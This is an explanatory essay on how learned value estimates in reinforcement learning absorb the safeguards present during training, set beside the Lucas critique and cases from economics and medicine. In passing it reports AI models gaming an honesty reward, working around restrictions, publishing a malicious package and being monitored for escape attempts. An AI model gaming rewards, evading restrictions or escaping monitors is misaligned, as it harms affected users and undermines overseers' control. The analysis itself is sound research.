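# How learned value estimates depend on the safeguards they were trained under

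## What does a value estimate predict, and where does a safeguard enter it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving numerical scores for the results. A value function predicts the total score the agent will collect from a given situation onwards. Engineers fit value functions to recorded experience and use them to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

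The agent rarely gathers that experience unsupervised. A filter may block some of its commands, a human may review others, a monitor may deduct points for bad conduct, and a backup system may undo damage. Each of these is a safeguard, meaning anything that prevents, corrects or penalises harmful actions. The safeguards and the rules for judging results together make up the oversight regime. A value function learned under one oversight regime predicts how well things go with those safeguards in place. If somebody later removes, weakens or tightens a safeguard (a regime change), the prediction can be wrong even though it was accurate when the agent learned it. Economists describe a closely related problem in the Lucas critique, which warns that a relation observed under one government rule may not hold after the rule changes. For learned value estimates, the open questions are when the error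 arises, how large it gets and what reduces it.

### States, actions and returns

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in terms of states, actions, dynamics and policies. A state $s$ is the variables that describe the agent's surroundings, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do to change them. For an agent that writes and runs computer code, the state might be the files on the machine, the instructions so far and the agent's permissions, and an action would be a command. The dynamics, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be partly random.

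Each action brings a reward $r(s,a)$, a single number. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Write $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the rewards at successive steps. The value function is the expected return:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \,\big]$$

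The value of state $s$ is the sum of discounted rewards the agent would collect by starting in $s$ and following its policy, averaged over the possible random outcomes along the way. This value depends on the policy, which appears explicitly in the formula, and on the dynamics, which enter through the expectation because they determine which states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the agent passes through.

A second formula makes the role of the dynamics easier to see. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ stand for the value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Then

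$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Because this relation holds at every step, a reviewer who checks one command also changes the values of the earlier states that lead to it, even those where no safeguard acts.

Researchers have long had methods for one half of this dependence, the effect of changing the policy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that "prediction" in this field means estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, and that off-policy methods estimate the return of one policy from data that a different policy produced. He adds that the label "off-policy" describes only the mismatch between the two policies and does not supply the assumptions that would connect them. These methods ordinarily assume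 that the dynamics are the same in the data and in use, but dismissing a reviewer can change the dynamics while leaving the policy unchanged.

Rawat also observes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had their own simulators and could generate millions of runs at negligible cost. In a simulator, they can easily fix a stale value function by switching the reviewer off and collecting new runs. This fix is much less attractive when the runs take place on a company's live database.

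### A reviewed command

Suppose a coding agent can finish a job with a safe command worth 6 or a risky command worth 10. One time in ten, the risky command also breaks something. A human reviewer catches 95% of these failures. A failure subtracts 2 from the 10 if she catches it and 100 if she misses it.

The average cost of a failure is then $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 100 = 6.9$, and the risky command is worth

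$$10 - 0.1 \times 6.9 = 9.31$$

An agent that learned by trial and error with this reviewer present would value the risky command at about 9.31 and correctly prefer it to the safe one. Without the reviewer, every failure subtracts 100, so the same command is worth $10 - 0.1 \times 100 = 0$. The command fails equally often in both cases, so the whole difference of 9.31 comes from the reviewer, but nothing in the learned number indicates this.

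If she catches a share $c$ of the failures, the value works out at

$$10 - 0.1\,[\,2c + 100(1-c)\,] = 9.8\,c$$

so the risky command beats the safe one only while $9.8c$ exceeds 6, which means a catch rate above about 61%. Suppose her workload doubles and the rate slips from 95% to 70%. The risky command is now worth 6.86, the agent's estimate of 9.31 is more than a third too high, and the agent still makes the right choice. At 50% the command is worth 4.9 and the choice is wrong. A large error in a value estimate may therefore do no harm, while a further small slip in oversight, near the point where the ranking flips, turns a good decision into a bad one.

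Mistakes in the two directions also lead to losses of different sizes. An agent that learned beside the reviewer and now works without her loses 6 per job on average by running the risky command. An agent that learned without a reviewer would value the risky command at 0, and if it then worked with a reviewer who catches 95%, it would lose 3.31 per job by being too cautious. The first agent's losses are also harder to notice because they are rare and large. Nine jobs in ten bring 10, and the tenth brings minus 90. After the reviewer leaves, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten jobs in a row go well, and anyone watching those ten would conclude that she had not been needed.

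The value also depends on the policy. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two commands has a value of about 7.66 with the reviewer and 3 without her. If the agent faces the same choice at every step without end and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum multiplies each figure by ten. Always running the risky command is then worth 93.1 with review and 0 without it, while always running the safe command is worth 60 either way.

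### Critics and reward models

In practice, the value function is a neural network called the critic. *Le Critique* (2026) uses the two terms interchangeably and describes the usual design for language models, a copy of the model with an extra output that produces one number. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that during training, the critic predicts from a prompt the reward that the policy is likely to earn. The training program subtracts this prediction from the actual reward to get the advantage. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the behaviour more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

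With the reviewer present and a critic that predicts 9.31, a clean run of the risky command has an advantage of 0.69, a caught failure has one of −1.31, and a missed failure has one of −99.31. Weighted by how often each occurs, these average to zero because the critic's prediction is correct. If the reviewer is removed and training continues, the average advantage drops to −9.31, and both the critic and the policy begin to adjust. If the reviewer is removed after training has ended, neither adjusts, and the agent keeps running the command.

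Some newer training methods, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), have no critic. GRPO has the model make several attempts at the same prompt and calculates the baseline from their scores. This removes the stored forecast, but the policy still depends on the safeguards because rewards earned under review shaped its preferences.

A reward model supplies the score itself. Developers need one wherever no program can check an answer. They show judges pairs of answers, record which one each judge prefers, and fit a network to predict the choice. The most common form, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, in which answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ receive scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and

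$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Equal scores mean the judge is equally likely to pick either answer, and a one-point lead means the judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. These predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. A reward model fitted this way therefore ranks answers but has no natural zero, and its score for a risky command alone can't show whether the command is worth running.

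The reward model and the critic also differ in whether they change during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a reward model that scores the finished output and stays fixed while the policy learns, which keeps the target stable. The critic keeps training as the policy changes, and at every token (a word or fragment of a word) it estimates the return to expect from there under the current policy. The reward model therefore reflects the judging rules in force when the judges gave their verdicts, however long ago that was. The critic's estimates adjust to the regime that training runs under, but only until training stops.

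For a language model that writes one answer and then stops, the distinction nearly disappears. The only reward comes at the last token, so if $\gamma = 1$, the return from any earlier point equals that final score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this fact to train a reward model that gives consistent scores to unfinished answers, and the same network can then serve as a critic. Outcome reward models are also effectively value estimates, since the textbook describes them as predicting at each token how likely an answer is to end up correct.

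When the model acts on the world, a critic's forecast for a command covers everything that happens afterwards, including who notices a failure and who repairs it. If a reward model receives only the text of the command, reviewers and backups can affect its scores only through the judgements or results in its training data.

### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard can stand between the action that the agent chooses and the action that takes place. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, these are the same thing. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) separates them by adding a term $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ really occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. One use of the term is to represent a shield, a filter that blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect. Write $f(b \mid s,a)$ for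 the chance that command $b$ runs when the agent picked $a$. An agent that learns from its own picks then faces the dynamics

$$\tilde{p}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b f(b \mid s,a)\, p(s' \mid s,b)$$

and the shield has merged with the world. If the reviewer reads commands before they run, and stops 95% of those about to fail at a cost of 2 in rework, the agent's value for picking the risky command is again 9.31. A record of the commands that really ran would look different, and learning algorithms differ in which of the two they use.

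Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put a safeguard in this position in the summer of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into permitted and suspect, which checks for attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task itself affects a value estimate, because it removes every later reward from the sum. Anthropic built a similar but modified classifier for its training environments, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the new monitoring.

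Other safeguards let the action go ahead and then repair the result, so they belong to the dynamics. For example, an operator who restores a database from last night's backup changes which state follows a destructive command. If the backup works 95% of the time and carries a penalty of 2, the risky command is again worth 9.31. A critic given only the chosen commands and returns could not distinguish the backup from the reviewer who reads commands in advance, though a company might well lose one and keep the other.

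An outsider may also do the repair. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model, convinced that it was inside a simulation, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after roughly an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The harm from such an action depends partly on how fast PyPI removes malicious packages. PyPI controls that speed, and an agent's developer might never learn that it had changed.

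A monitor that deducts points works differently because it changes only the reward, not what the commands do. Suppose failures affect the agent's score only through a monitor, which detects 90% of them and deducts 50 points each time. The risky command then scores $10 - 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 50 = 5.5$ on average, and the agent prefers the safe one. If the monitor is then switched off, the risky command scores 10, so the old estimate is too low as a forecast of reward, whereas losing the reviewer made it too high. The damage to the database is the same with or without the monitor. Whether a value estimate is wrong after such a change therefore depends on whether it was meant to predict the score or the harm.

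The estimate includes whatever the scorer rewards, intended or not. In February 2026 Anthropic found that a model in training, Mythos Preview, kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. A critic trained on those scores would have assigned a high value to disclaimers. The model had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this habit to other training environments whose prompts did include one.

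Finally, developers decide which experience to keep. Suppose there is no reviewer, so every failure reduces the return by the full 100, and a clean-up script deletes 95% of the failed runs before developers fit the value function. Of 1,000 runs, the 900 clean ones and 5 of the 100 failures remain. The estimate is $10 - 100 \times 5/905$, or about 9.45, but the true value is 0. The script removes failures from the records but doesn't prevent damage to the database, so the estimate is wrong from the first day, even without a regime change. Deleting a smaller share of the failures produces a smaller bias.

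A ban on the risky command, by contrast, leaves no runs of it in the data, so any value the network assigns to it is extrapolated from other commands. The missing condition is what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every action whose value one wants to estimate must sometimes occur in the data. AI companies select training experience on a large scale. Anthropic responded to signs of cheating in Mythos Preview by discarding three days of training and resuming from an earlier copy of the model. During a freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. There were good reasons for this, but a model trained on what remains has less experience of the situations the company removed.

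Large AI companies oversee their models differently depending on the use, and they changed that oversight repeatedly in 2026. Anthropic runs its public models with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, but reduces those safeguards for outside evaluators of cyber skills and some early partners. OpenAI switched off its production classifiers for the internal test in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after the model worked around restrictions, added a monitor that can stop a session partway through, restored limited access, and kept tuning the new safeguards to interrupt less often.

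## What did Lucas show about predictions made under one rule?

Economists faced this problem with the large statistical models that governments were using for advice by the early 1970s. They had fitted the models' equations to decades of figures on prices, wages, spending and investment. One fitted relation was the Phillips curve, which showed lower unemployment in years of higher inflation. Many advisers believed that a government could therefore raise employment by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the models could not support such advice, however closely they fitted the past, because the fitted relations depended on the public policy of the time.

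### Parameters that move with the rule

Write $y_t$ for the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ for tax rates and other outside influences, and $\varepsilon_t$ for random shocks. The models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, inserted a proposed path of taxes for $x$, and compared the results with those of other paths. The method works only if $\theta$ stays the same when the government changes how it chooses $x$.

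Lucas saw no reason why it should. The numbers in $\theta$ summarise decisions by households and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A household spends according to what it thinks it will earn, and a firm invests according to the taxes it thinks it will pay. Sensible expectations about taxes depend in turn on how the government behaves. He therefore gave the government's rule its own parameters, $\lambda$, and made $\theta$ a function of them:

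$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ stands for random departures from the rule. A new rule $\lambda'$ changes the values of $x$, which the old model can handle. But it also changes $\theta(\lambda)$ to $\theta(\lambda')$, and data from the old rule can only be used to estimate $\theta(\lambda)$. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". In his argument, even economists who knew $\theta(\lambda)$ exactly would wrongly forecast what happens under the new rule.

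A value estimate has the same weakness. Running a thousand more jobs with the reviewer in place would only have confirmed the estimate of 9.31 for the risky command. In that example, however, only the reviewer changes, whereas Lucas's argument is about people who change their behavior when the rule changes.

Lucas granted that the models forecast the next few quarters well. He attributed this to the forecasters' habits. They refitted their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947, and shifted an equation's intercept whenever its recent errors all fell on one side. These habits work well when $\theta$ drifts. If $\theta$ takes a random step each period, a forecaster who keeps up with the drift makes small errors about next quarter, but uncertainty grows without limit as the forecast reaches further ahead. A critic that keeps training adapts to its oversight regime in much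 the same way, and its recent accuracy is equally weak evidence of how accurate it would be under a different regime.

### A tax credit that comes and goes

An investment tax credit refunds a share $\Psi$ of what a firm pays for new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such measures raise investment, implicitly assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner.

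Lucas calculated how much this matters. A machine with a list price of 1 costs $1-\Psi$ while the credit is on. After a year a share $\delta$ of it has worn out, and the rest is worth whatever a firm would then pay for new equipment, so a credit next year lowers the resale value of a machine bought today. Let $p$ be the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, $q$ the chance that a credit now absent begins, and $r$ the annual cost of capital. Buying while the credit is on saves $(1+r)\Psi$, counted in next year's money, and brings an expected resale loss of $p(1-\delta)\Psi$. Buying while it is off saves nothing and brings an expected loss of $q(1-\delta)\Psi$. The extra capital that firms want when the credit is on is proportional to the difference:

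$$\Psi\,\big[\,1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)\,\big]$$

He set $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$. For a credit that firms believe is permanent ($p=1$, $q=0$), the bracket equals 0.29. For one that stays off for five years on average and then lasts one year ($p=0$, $q=0.2$), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. If the credit switches on and off every year, the bracket is about 7 times the permanent value. Only the government's rule differs between the three cases. The machines, the customers and the cost of capital are the same.

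These figures indicate only orders of magnitude. Lucas expected the figure of 4.5 to shrink somewhat with more realistic delays in investment. He also thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out the true effect of the credit that the United States introduced in 1962, because it was new and nobody knew what rule firms believed it followed.

His treatment of the Phillips curve shows that a relation can fit well and still offer a government nothing to exploit. Suppliers see the price in their own market but can't tell at once whether all prices have risen or only theirs. They produce more when prices rise faster than they expected:

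$$\text{output} - \text{trend} = s \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

While people expect 2% inflation, output is higher in years when inflation exceeds 2%, so anyone who fits a line to data from that period finds a trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 6%, people come to expect 6% and the gain in output disappears. The slope of the line also changes, because it is proportional to $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of prices between markets and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level. This fraction is one half when the variances are equal, but falls to one fifth if an erratic government quadruples $\sigma^2$, because suppliers learn that a higher price usually means general inflation.

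How long the forecast error lasts depends on the policy change. Lucas considers a consumer who estimates her lasting income from a weighted average of past income, and a government that announces a permanent supplement to it. She immediately raises her spending by the full amount. The equation was fitted when she revised her estimate slowly, so it forecasts a gradual rise. If the weights in her average shrink by 30% a year and her discount factor is 0.95, the forecast is 34% of the true effect in the first year and 89% in the sixth. If the supplement instead grows every year, the forecast generally never matches the true effect.

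Lucas thought economists could forecast the effect of a new rule if it was fixed, announced by the government, and understood by the public. The economist models how consumers and firms make decisions, assuming that consumers' tastes and firms' technology stay the same, and works out what each would choose under the new rule. He thought no model would ever be able to forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced changes.

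### The guards at Fort Knox

Popular accounts often illustrate the critique with Fort Knox, the Kentucky army post where the US government keeps much of its gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, however many guards it had. If the government dismissed the guards, thieves would reconsider whether to try. An analyst who looked only at the robbery record might miss this and conclude that the guards are a waste of money.

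The Mercatus Center's *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas* presents this as an example economists like to cite, but it doesn't come from Lucas's paper. Writers often credit Tim Harford's book *The Undercover Economist Strikes Back* (2014), but a July 2007 blog post, *Jokes and the Lucas Critique* on Sinclair's Musings, already quotes it from Wikipedia. It is unclear who first thought of it.

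The records in this example include no unguarded year, so they lack overlap. The guards also work mainly by deterring attempts, so the number of attempts would change if the guards left. A structural modeller would try to describe the thief's choice, which depends on the value of the gold, the length of the prison sentence and the chance of escape. A record of zero robberies gives almost no evidence of how thieves weigh these factors, so the modeller needs other data, perhaps from banks that employ different numbers of guards.

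### Which parts stay the same?

Lucas wrote that most of his essay was implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, and that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated much of its criticism. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had made the central point by 1938, when he asked how "autonomous" a relation is, meaning how well it holds up when other parts of the system change. His former student Trygve Haavelmo gave the standard illustration in 1944. A driver on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and the car's speed. He can use the relation to drive on that road, but he learns nothing from it about how the engine works, and it fails if the engine or the road changes.

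In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz pointed out that a relation is structural only with respect to a particular set of changes. The throttle relation still holds after a change of driver but fails after a change of engine, so calling it structural is meaningless unless we name the change. Similarly, a value estimate may still hold under a new monitor but fail after the loss of a backup.

Economists still disagree about how to find relations that will hold when policy changes. James Heckman, Michael Keane, Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston defend structural models because a new policy, almost by definition, differs from the ones in the data. An experiment measures what one programme did to the people in it. To forecast the effects of a different programme, an economist needs quantities that stay the same under both, and a structural model specifies what those are.

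In a 2010 essay on what they called the credibility revolution, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke trusted research designs more than models. A good design, such as a lottery or an abrupt change in the law, isolates one cause with few assumptions. A structural model may need assumptions about what people know, how they form expectations and the shape of their preferences, and its conclusions can depend on untested choices. In their example, economists often simulate a proposed company merger with an estimated demand curve and a theory of how firms compete, whereas Angrist and Pischke would look first at what happened to prices after earlier mergers.

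Nevo and Whinston replied that a proposed merger may be unlike any earlier one. The record of past mergers can also be skewed, as filtered training data can, because a competition authority that blocks the most harmful mergers leaves mostly mild ones to study. Keane argued more generally that design-based studies also rest on strong assumptions but leave more of them unstated.

The sceptics have one good point, about how structural modellers decide what stays the same. Noahpinion's *The Lucas Critique and Hard Money* (2012) describes this as a judgement call. If the parts of a model sound like things a government can't influence, economists accept the model as safe from the critique and rarely look for evidence. Real-business-cycle models passed because they attribute booms and slumps to "technology shocks", which sound beyond any government's control. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models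 Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) applies the critique to the models that Lucas and his followers built, which had to be drastically simplified before they produced any numbers.

A policy can also change people's preferences. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a fuel tax. People buy less fuel because it costs more, and Lucas's consumers might also save more because they take the tax as a bad sign. But the tax may also make people care about the environment, or provoke a boycott that spreads from person to person, and a model with fixed preferences misses both effects. Some historical evidence supports this worry. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, re-estimated a standard model of optimising households and firms as if in the early 1970s, using only the data available at each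 date. The model's supposedly stable parameters shifted markedly, and it would have behaved much like the old Phillips curve.

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon, whose work Grossman discusses in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, raised a logical objection to the method of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent. They showed that it is open to Lucas's own critique. The method compares an economy that always has rule A with one that always has rule B. But a government that consults an economist is thinking of switching from A to B. If people know that governments switch rules, their behaviour under A already reflects the chance of B.

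### Marschak's maxim

Much of this dispute matters less once the economist has a specific question. Marschak argued in 1953 that the knowledge a forecaster needs depends on the decision at hand, and Heckman later named this Marschak's maxim. To answer a policy question, an economist needs to know only the mechanisms, or combinations of them, that the policy affects.

Marschak's own illustration was a taxed monopolist, and some numbers make it concrete. Suppose customers buy $100 - P$ units at price $P$, each unit costs 20 to make, and the government takes a tax $T$ per unit. The most profitable output is

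$$\frac{100 - 20 - T}{2} = 40 - \frac{T}{2}$$

If the tax has been 0 in some years and 20 in others, the records contain outputs of 40 and 30. A straight line through them correctly predicts 35 for a tax of 10, and the economist needs to know nothing about demand or cost. If the tax has always been 0, output has always been 40, and the economist can't estimate a slope from the records. Predicting output under a new tax then requires knowledge of the market, but only of the gap between 100 and 20 and the steepness of demand. If the government instead caps the price at 50, the monopolist sells 50 units, which the economist can predict only by knowing the demand curve.

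The reviewed command works the same way. An engineer who saw that its value was 9.31 at a 95% catch rate and 6.86 at 70% could extend a line through those two points and get the correct value of 0 for no reviewer, without knowing why commands fail. The line would give the wrong value if commands also failed more often once the reviewer left.

In 2009, Raj Chetty turned the maxim into a research programme called sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a measurable response that is enough to answer a policy question, whatever mechanisms produce it. In a competitive market, a small rise in a tax causes a loss to society equal to the existing tax times the fall in sales. If the tax is 10 and a rise of 1 reduces sales by 4 units, the loss is about 40, which can be calculated without estimating anyone's preferences. However, the response is measured at a tax of 10 and may be quite different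 at a tax of 50.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, extend this approach to whole rules. A central bank usually sets interest rates by a rough rule but sometimes departs from it, either with an immediate surprise or by announcing a future departure. McKay and Wolf prove that the effects of all such departures, measured under the old rule, are enough to calculate what would happen under a new one.

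Suppose the economy suffers a rise in costs whose effects last two periods. Let $i$ and $g$ be the resulting paths of interest rates and inflation under the old rule, and let $\nu$ be a pair of departures, one for now and one for the next period, both announced today. The tables $M_i$ and $M_g$ hold their measured effects on interest rates and inflation. If the new rule would set the interest rate at $\phi$ times inflation, one solves

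$$i + M_i\,\nu = \phi\,(g + M_g\,\nu)$$

This amounts to two equations, one per period, in two unknowns. With these departures, the old rule produces exactly the interest rates that the new rule would have produced, and people expect those rates from the start. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha had earlier proposed a new surprise in every period instead. Their method also makes interest rates follow the new rule, but people never anticipate the surprises, so their expectations are still based on the old rule.

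The proof assumes that effects are proportional to their causes and that people care about the rule only through the interest rates they expect. The first condition makes the method unsuitable for a large permanent change, such as a new inflation target. The second fails if people read the bank's decisions as clues to what it knows about the economy. In practice, data limit the method, because a rule that matters for many periods requires equally many distinct kinds of departure. McKay and Wolf had two, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with gradual effects, and combined them to match each new rule as closely as possible. They imitated four of the five alternative rules quite accurately, but not a fixed interest rate. This accuracy measures only how closely they reproduced the rules. They couldn't check their forecasts against outcomes, because no central bank then adopted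 those rules.

### Did the fitted equations break?

The record does not clearly show that fitted equations failed when governments changed policy, as Lucas's argument implies they should have. Estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour indicate that its rule changed over the last decades of the twentieth century. Yet statistical tests often found no break in equations that relate output, inflation and interest rates to their own past values. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported that some models with explicit expectations, the kind meant to meet Lucas's objection, were less stable than simple backward-looking equations.

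In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2005) took plausible models in which people look ahead and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own. The fitted equations changed little. On his account, Lucas's mechanism operated, but the historical changes were too small, and the equations too insensitive, for it to matter much.

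Other researchers blame the tests. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which he had confirmed that the critique was quantitatively important. The usual test, which checks whether an equation's coefficients stay constant while the behaviour of the policy variable changes, could not detect the problem in samples of realistic length. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated a policy shift the size of the Federal Reserve's. This shift changed both the coefficients and the size of the random errors, and the change in the errors kept standard tests from detecting the change in the coefficients. Once they corrected for this, the evidence supported the critique, and the correction mattered in US data too.

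The reviewed command shows how easily a test can miss a real change. If the catch rate falls from 95% to 90%, the number of missed failures doubles and the command's value falls from 9.31 to 8.82. But results for single jobs range from 10 down to −90, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it takes roughly 1,650 jobs for the shortfall to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. Macroeconomists seldom have more than a few hundred quarterly observations.

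Rudebusch's explanation and Lindé's can both be true, and they have different practical consequences. If the equations barely changed, using them was harmless, but if they changed and the tests didn't detect it, advisers unknowingly relied on wrong numbers. We can learn little from either explanation about a change far larger than those in the record, such as the complete removal of a rule.

### Teachers, cameras and two pay rules

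*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) covers the removal of a rule as well as an adjustment to one. The study took place in one-teacher schools run by the organisation Seva Mandir in rural Rajasthan, India, where teachers were absent 44% of the time. In September 2003 Seva Mandir gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day, and a tamper-proof clock stamped the pictures. Teachers in these schools received 500 rupees a month for attending up to 10 days and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees and the usual reminders. Over the next 30 months absence averaged 21% with cameras and 42% without.

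The experiment measured the effect of this one package. It could not separate the cameras from the money, or show what another pay scale would do. For that, Duflo and colleagues built a model of the teacher's daily choice, and its core is a value function. Let $d$ be the days worked so far this month and $w(d)$ the monthly pay for $d$ days. On day $t$ the teacher's expected value is

$$V_t(d) = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big\{\, \mu + \varepsilon_t + V_{t+1}(d),\;\; V_{t+1}(d+1) \,\big\}$$

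and after the last day it is $\beta\, w(d)$. The first option is to stay at home, which is worth $\mu$ on average plus the day's random variation $\varepsilon_t$. The second is to work and carry one more day towards the bonus. The number $\beta$ converts rupees into the same units as time off. The pay rule enters only through $w$, so to forecast a new scale one replaces $w$, keeps $\mu$ and $\beta$, and calculates $V$ again. A critic stores only the equivalent of $V$, with the rule already mixed in.

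They estimated $\beta$ by comparing attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. A teacher who has worked only 5 days by the 21st can't earn a bonus that month, so he has no financial reason to come in until the count restarts on the 1st. Teachers in this position were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of a month than on the last day of the month before. Attendance didn't jump among teachers who were already earning the bonus.

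They fitted eight versions of the model, which differ mainly in how much teachers vary and whether absences come in runs. As a first check, they set the bonus to zero and compared the predicted attendance with attendance in the comparison schools. The second check used a new pay scale, which Seva Mandir introduced in December 2006, after they had written a first version of the paper. The new scale was 700 rupees for up to 12 days and 70 for each further day. The table gives average days worked per month for five of the versions.

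| | Original scale | No bonus | New scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual attendance | 17.16 | 12.9 | 17.39 |
| All teachers alike | 17.23 | 1.31 | 21.47 |
| Each teacher values time off differently | 17.30 | 6.96 | 19.98 |
| Two types of teacher, absences in runs | 16.75 | 12.90 | 17.77 |
| Varied teachers, absence depends on the day before | 18.38 | 9.77 | 20.16 |
| The same, fitted only to days around the turn of the month | 17.60 | 11.31 | 19.28 |

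Every version of the model comes close to the average attendance under the pay scale that produced the data, but without the bonus their forecasts range from about 1 day to 13. The version that treats all teachers alike fits the original average almost perfectly, yet it predicts that the schools would practically close if Seva Mandir stopped the bonus. Its structural form did not prevent this error, because its assumption about teachers was wrong. The mistake could not be seen from the average, but it shows in the daily attendance records, which are fitted far better by the version in which each teacher values time off differently.

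The version with two types matched the comparison schools exactly and missed the new scale by 0.38 days, less than its margin of error. Simply predicting, without a model, that attendance would stay at 17.16 days would have missed by 0.23 days, a smaller error than that of any of the eight versions. For the loss of the bonus, the same prediction would have been wrong by more than four days. The old average was a good predictor when the pay scale was adjusted but not when it was removed, which fits Rudebusch's explanation of why macroeconomic equations appeared so stable.

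The comparison-school check also has a weakness. Those schools lacked both cameras and bonuses, whereas the model removes only the bonus. If cameras alone had raised attendance, a correct model would have predicted higher attendance than the comparison schools had. A match therefore supports two claims together, both of which Duflo and colleagues accept: that the model is right and that the cameras had little effect apart from the pay.

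They also used the model to design a cheaper scheme. They calculated that Seva Mandir could have had the same attendance for 22% less money by paying 75 rupees a day only for days beyond the 21st. They warn that the simulations may become less valid for a scheme like this one, which is well outside the pay scales that teachers had worked under.

Duflo and colleagues also describe a later programme for government nurses in Rajasthan, which supports their view that the money mattered more than the monitoring. The nurses had been absent about 44% of the time. The state introduced time-stamped attendance records and announced that nurses absent half the time would lose half their pay. While it enforced the penalty, absence fell by about half. After a few months officials began to grant many exemptions, and absence soon returned to the level of nurses outside the programme. The time stamps continued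 throughout, so checking only whether the monitoring was still running would not have revealed the regime change.

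## Have prediction models failed because protection was already in their data?

In Rajasthan, teachers and nurses changed how often they came to work when the pay rules changed, but a prediction can also go wrong when people don't change their behaviour. If a hospital gives certain patients extra care and they do well, a model fitted to the hospital's records will rate such patients as low-risk. A doctor who relies on that rating may withhold the care that helped them do well. Researchers found errors of this kind in medicine and child welfare before anyone had withdrawn the protection. In American mortgage lending, the protection weakened first, and borrowers then defaulted far more often than a model fitted to earlier loans predicted.

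### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published an evaluation of the methods in 1997. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

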